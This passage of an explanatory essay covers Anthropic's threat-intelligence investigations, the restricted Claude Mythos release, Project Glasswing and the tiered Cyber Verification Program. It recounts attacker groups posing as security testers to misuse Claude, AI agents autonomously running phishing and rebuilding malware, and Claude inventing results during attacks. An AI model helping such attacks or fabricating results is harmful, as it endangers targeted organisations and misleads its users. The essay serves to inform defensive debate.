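Basu presents this mainly as an advantage, but it also invites an objection. A private company is examining its customers' conversations, deciding which of them are threats and accusing governments of crimes. Intelligence agencies in democracies usually answer to courts or legislatures, but Anthropic decides for itself whom to investigate, how certain it needs to be and when to share its findings.

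The details Anthropic gathers can be personal. It reported that two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates at a university in Hunan province, and described what they studied, where one had interned and which company that person was applying to. It did not name them, but acquaintances might well recognise them. Banned users can appeal to Anthropic, but someone described in a public report has no obvious way to contest what it says.

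The objection is weaker as an argument against investigating at all, because Anthropic cannot stop people from misusing Claude without looking at how they use it. If it had not looked, GTG-1002 could have carried on. Unlike a state agency, Anthropic also has no power to arrest anyone or tap their phones. The objection is stronger when Anthropic accuses a government on evidence that it shows only to partners it chooses.

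Another controversy concerns Anthropic's corporate security staff, who protect its offices and employees and are separate from Klein's team. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026), an article for The American Prospect, describes how the staff track protests and activists. In one case, a contractor warned them about an hour ahead that a protest would start early, and they took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed activism among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

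Boguslaw does not mention Klein or the Threat Intelligence team, so the article is not evidence about their work, but one of its examples involves Claude. Anthropic reported a man to the San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its internal policy, and Boguslaw does not say which Anthropic team found them.

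## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and the argument from cyber defence

In its November 2025 report on the espionage group GTG-1002, Anthropic argued that it should keep developing and releasing models despite the scale at which hackers can misuse them, because the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Klein has made a similar argument, and in 2026 Anthropic used this reasoning to decide who could have access to its most capable models.

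### The case for giving defenders AI

The argument starts from dual use. A model that refused all security work would turn away defenders as well as attackers, and also people outside the security profession. In Anthropic's August 2025 video, one speaker says that people who appear to be web developers often ask Claude about a strange file on a malfunctioning server, and Claude tells them it is malware and explains how to clean it up.

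Skilled defenders are also scarce. In conversation, the speakers roughly estimate the shortage at half a million people, and they hope AI agents could fill part of the gap. The church that GTG-2002 extorted, for example, probably had no automated defences.

The speakers conclude that "you need essentially AI to protect against AI" because attacks now move too fast for people to review each alert. Later cases support this. In one that Anthropic reported in September 2026, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a company with nobody on duty overnight could miss the whole attack.

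Anthropic cites its own investigators as an example, saying they used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data from the GTG-1002 case. It does not say which tasks Claude did, how much time this saved or how often the investigators had to correct it. The error rate matters because Claude had invented results when the attackers used it. Because the example is about analysing an attack, it also doesn't show how well Claude can help stop one.

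These points make a good case for giving defenders capable AI. They don't show that everyone else should have it too, or that defenders will gain more from it than attackers will.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos Preview found nearly all the vulnerabilities without human guidance and wrote working attacks for many of them.

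Anthropic could not easily have left this ability out, because it comes directly from the model's general skill with software. A model that understands a complex program well enough to repair it can usually find ways to break it.

The danger was that attackers would exploit such flaws before anyone could fix them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that a draft announcement, leaked through a misconfigured website, warned of future models that could exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

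Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

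By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. That brought the total to about 200, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. By then the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

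Klein spoke about Mythos at the SANS summit on 20 April, two weeks after the announcement. "It's very good at finding vulnerabilities and chaining them together for an exploit," he said, and told the audience to rethink their view of risk. He added, "There is a trade-off that we have to balance out." SiliconANGLE does not quote him explaining it, but he probably meant that wider access would help more defenders and also give attackers more chances to misuse the model.

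Klein promised transparency in the same remarks, and Anthropic has kept that promise fairly well. He said a study of about 800 malicious actors would appear soon, and the company published it in June. But SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic still tightly controlled information about Mythos, and in June the company declined to name the new Glasswing members. Some secrecy is hard to avoid. For unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let it prove later what it had found without telling attackers now.

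### How Anthropic tries to separate defenders from attackers

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other AI developer had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. Such safeguards would have to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. A week later, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class.

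Anthropic managed this by accepting less precise safeguards. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 blocked dual-use cyber work, so its safeguards hindered defenders as well as attackers. When a classifier flagged a cybersecurity request, an older, weaker model answered it and the user received a notice. The later models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

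For defenders, the way past these blocks is the Cyber Verification Program. Anyone can use Claude's public models to review their own code, fix known problems or sort through security alerts. Someone whose work involves analysing malware or testing whether a flaw is exploitable may need to apply. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

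| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

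Every tier still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 both posed as security testers, and Claude had no way to check. Applicants to the programme now have to prove that they do this work. Individuals show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. An established testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

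Checking identity does not prevent misuse by someone who steals an approved account or infiltrates an approved organisation. To make theft harder, Anthropic currently allows only API keys that expire within seven days for Defense Access, and it will allow none from 15 December 2026. Infiltration may be harder to stop, because Defense Access applies to every user on a Team plan. A North Korean worker who had fooled a small company into hiring them could get it automatically. Red Team Access requires background checks, which should help, though these workers specialise in false identities. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

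Anthropic also gives people the results of Mythos without letting them prompt it directly. Since August 2026, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way. This seems safer than direct access, though a list of flaws is still dangerous if it reaches the wrong person.

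### Who has access in late 2026

By early December 2026, Mythos was no longer limited to a few large organisations. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, and independent researchers and volunteer open-source maintainers can apply. The programme's rules allow individuals into Defense Access, although Anthropic's product page still describes access as limited to vetted organisations. Life scientists can apply through a separate programme. Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access, and the general public gets Fable.

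The US government also has a say in who can use Claude Mythos. In the summer of 2026, a US export-control order suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations after the government approved it.

Some legitimate organisations may still not qualify. In its October guidance, Anthropic says it considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, and that it is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

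### Whether defenders are gaining

Guru and colleagues believe that capable AI will benefit defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. They expect AI to find bugs before new software ships, which would leave attackers with fewer to exploit. But they say this outcome depends on industry, government and civil society treating the problem as urgent.

This is a forecast, and the 832 banned accounts in their study do little to support it, because they show what attackers did with Claude and the forecast depends on how much defenders do with it. Software makers provide better evidence. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.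 Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He also warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, because attackers can find the same flaws.

The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 shows how an attacker can benefit in the meantime. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Its AI agents registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions.

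Security companies used to be able to slow such a group down by learning to recognise its malware, because the attackers then had to spend time and money building a new version. GTG-20006 left this rebuilding to its AI agents, and Anthropic concluded that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders".

That goes further than the evidence. In the next lines Anthropic says attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory". It does not report how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded. The problem also mainly affects tools that recognise known malware. A security team may still notice an unfamiliar device logging in to an email account, however often the attackers rewrite their code. Even so, the case is evidence against the idea that AI already gives defenders an overall advantage.

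It also shows that restricting Mythos can do little about attackers who don't need it. GTG-20006 and the other hackers in the September report used Anthropic's less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That is encouraging, but when the reporting period ended, few people had access to Mythos and Fable had been public for less than three months.

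In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers were combining free hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. According to CyberScoop, the agency believed good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

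For many organisations, installing updates and protecting passwords may matter more than getting access to Mythos. This only partly fits the defence argument, because although AI can help an understaffed organisation with these basics, the organisations that neglect them may also be slow to adopt AI tools.

The NCSC's reassurance was about past attacks. Its assessment soon became more worrying, and on 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, even though the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch within hours. Good practice may still work against such models, but organisations will have to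 apply it much faster.

### Objections and Anthropic's replies

Anthropic profits from the argument that defenders need AI if attackers have it, because it sells AI to defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies also hold power, because they help decide which defenders have an edge when they choose who gets the strongest models.

Anthropic's response has included the Glasswing donations and a $35 million fund for open-source security, although the fund pays out in Claude credits. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run large projects like Glasswing, which would do more than the funding to address the concern about power. Even if Anthropic has a commercial motive, some of the benefits are real, since the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux developers have patched the flaws it described in April.

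Blocks can also hinder legitimate work. "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI," Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief. Lambert was promoting his company's verified access, but the complaint is fair. Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse permitted work even for approved users, and says it is trying to reduce these errors. Independent researchers, however skilled, can't apply for Red Team Access.

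Users can at least see the cybersecurity blocks and complain about them. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had also planned to make it less effective at developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an online essay, objected that researchers could not report mistakes they couldn't see, and that a few people at one company were deciding what everyone else could use AI for. Anthropic made those safeguards visible within days. Only the second objection applies to the cybersecurity blocks, which were visible from the start.

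Open-weight models are a harder problem, because users can remove their restrictions and no verification programme can keep attackers away from them. Anthropic's reply is that restricting Mythos gives defenders more time. In June 2026 the company predicted that many others would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests for catastrophic risks, had told The Wall Street Journal in November 2025 that unless defenders had "a very substantial permanent advantage", "we maybe lose this race".

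Anthropic estimates that defenders' head start could begin to run out in December 2026. Its value depends on how many flaws they fix before then. In June, Anthropic announced that its partners had found 10,000 flaws, but that figure doesn't show how many had been fixed.
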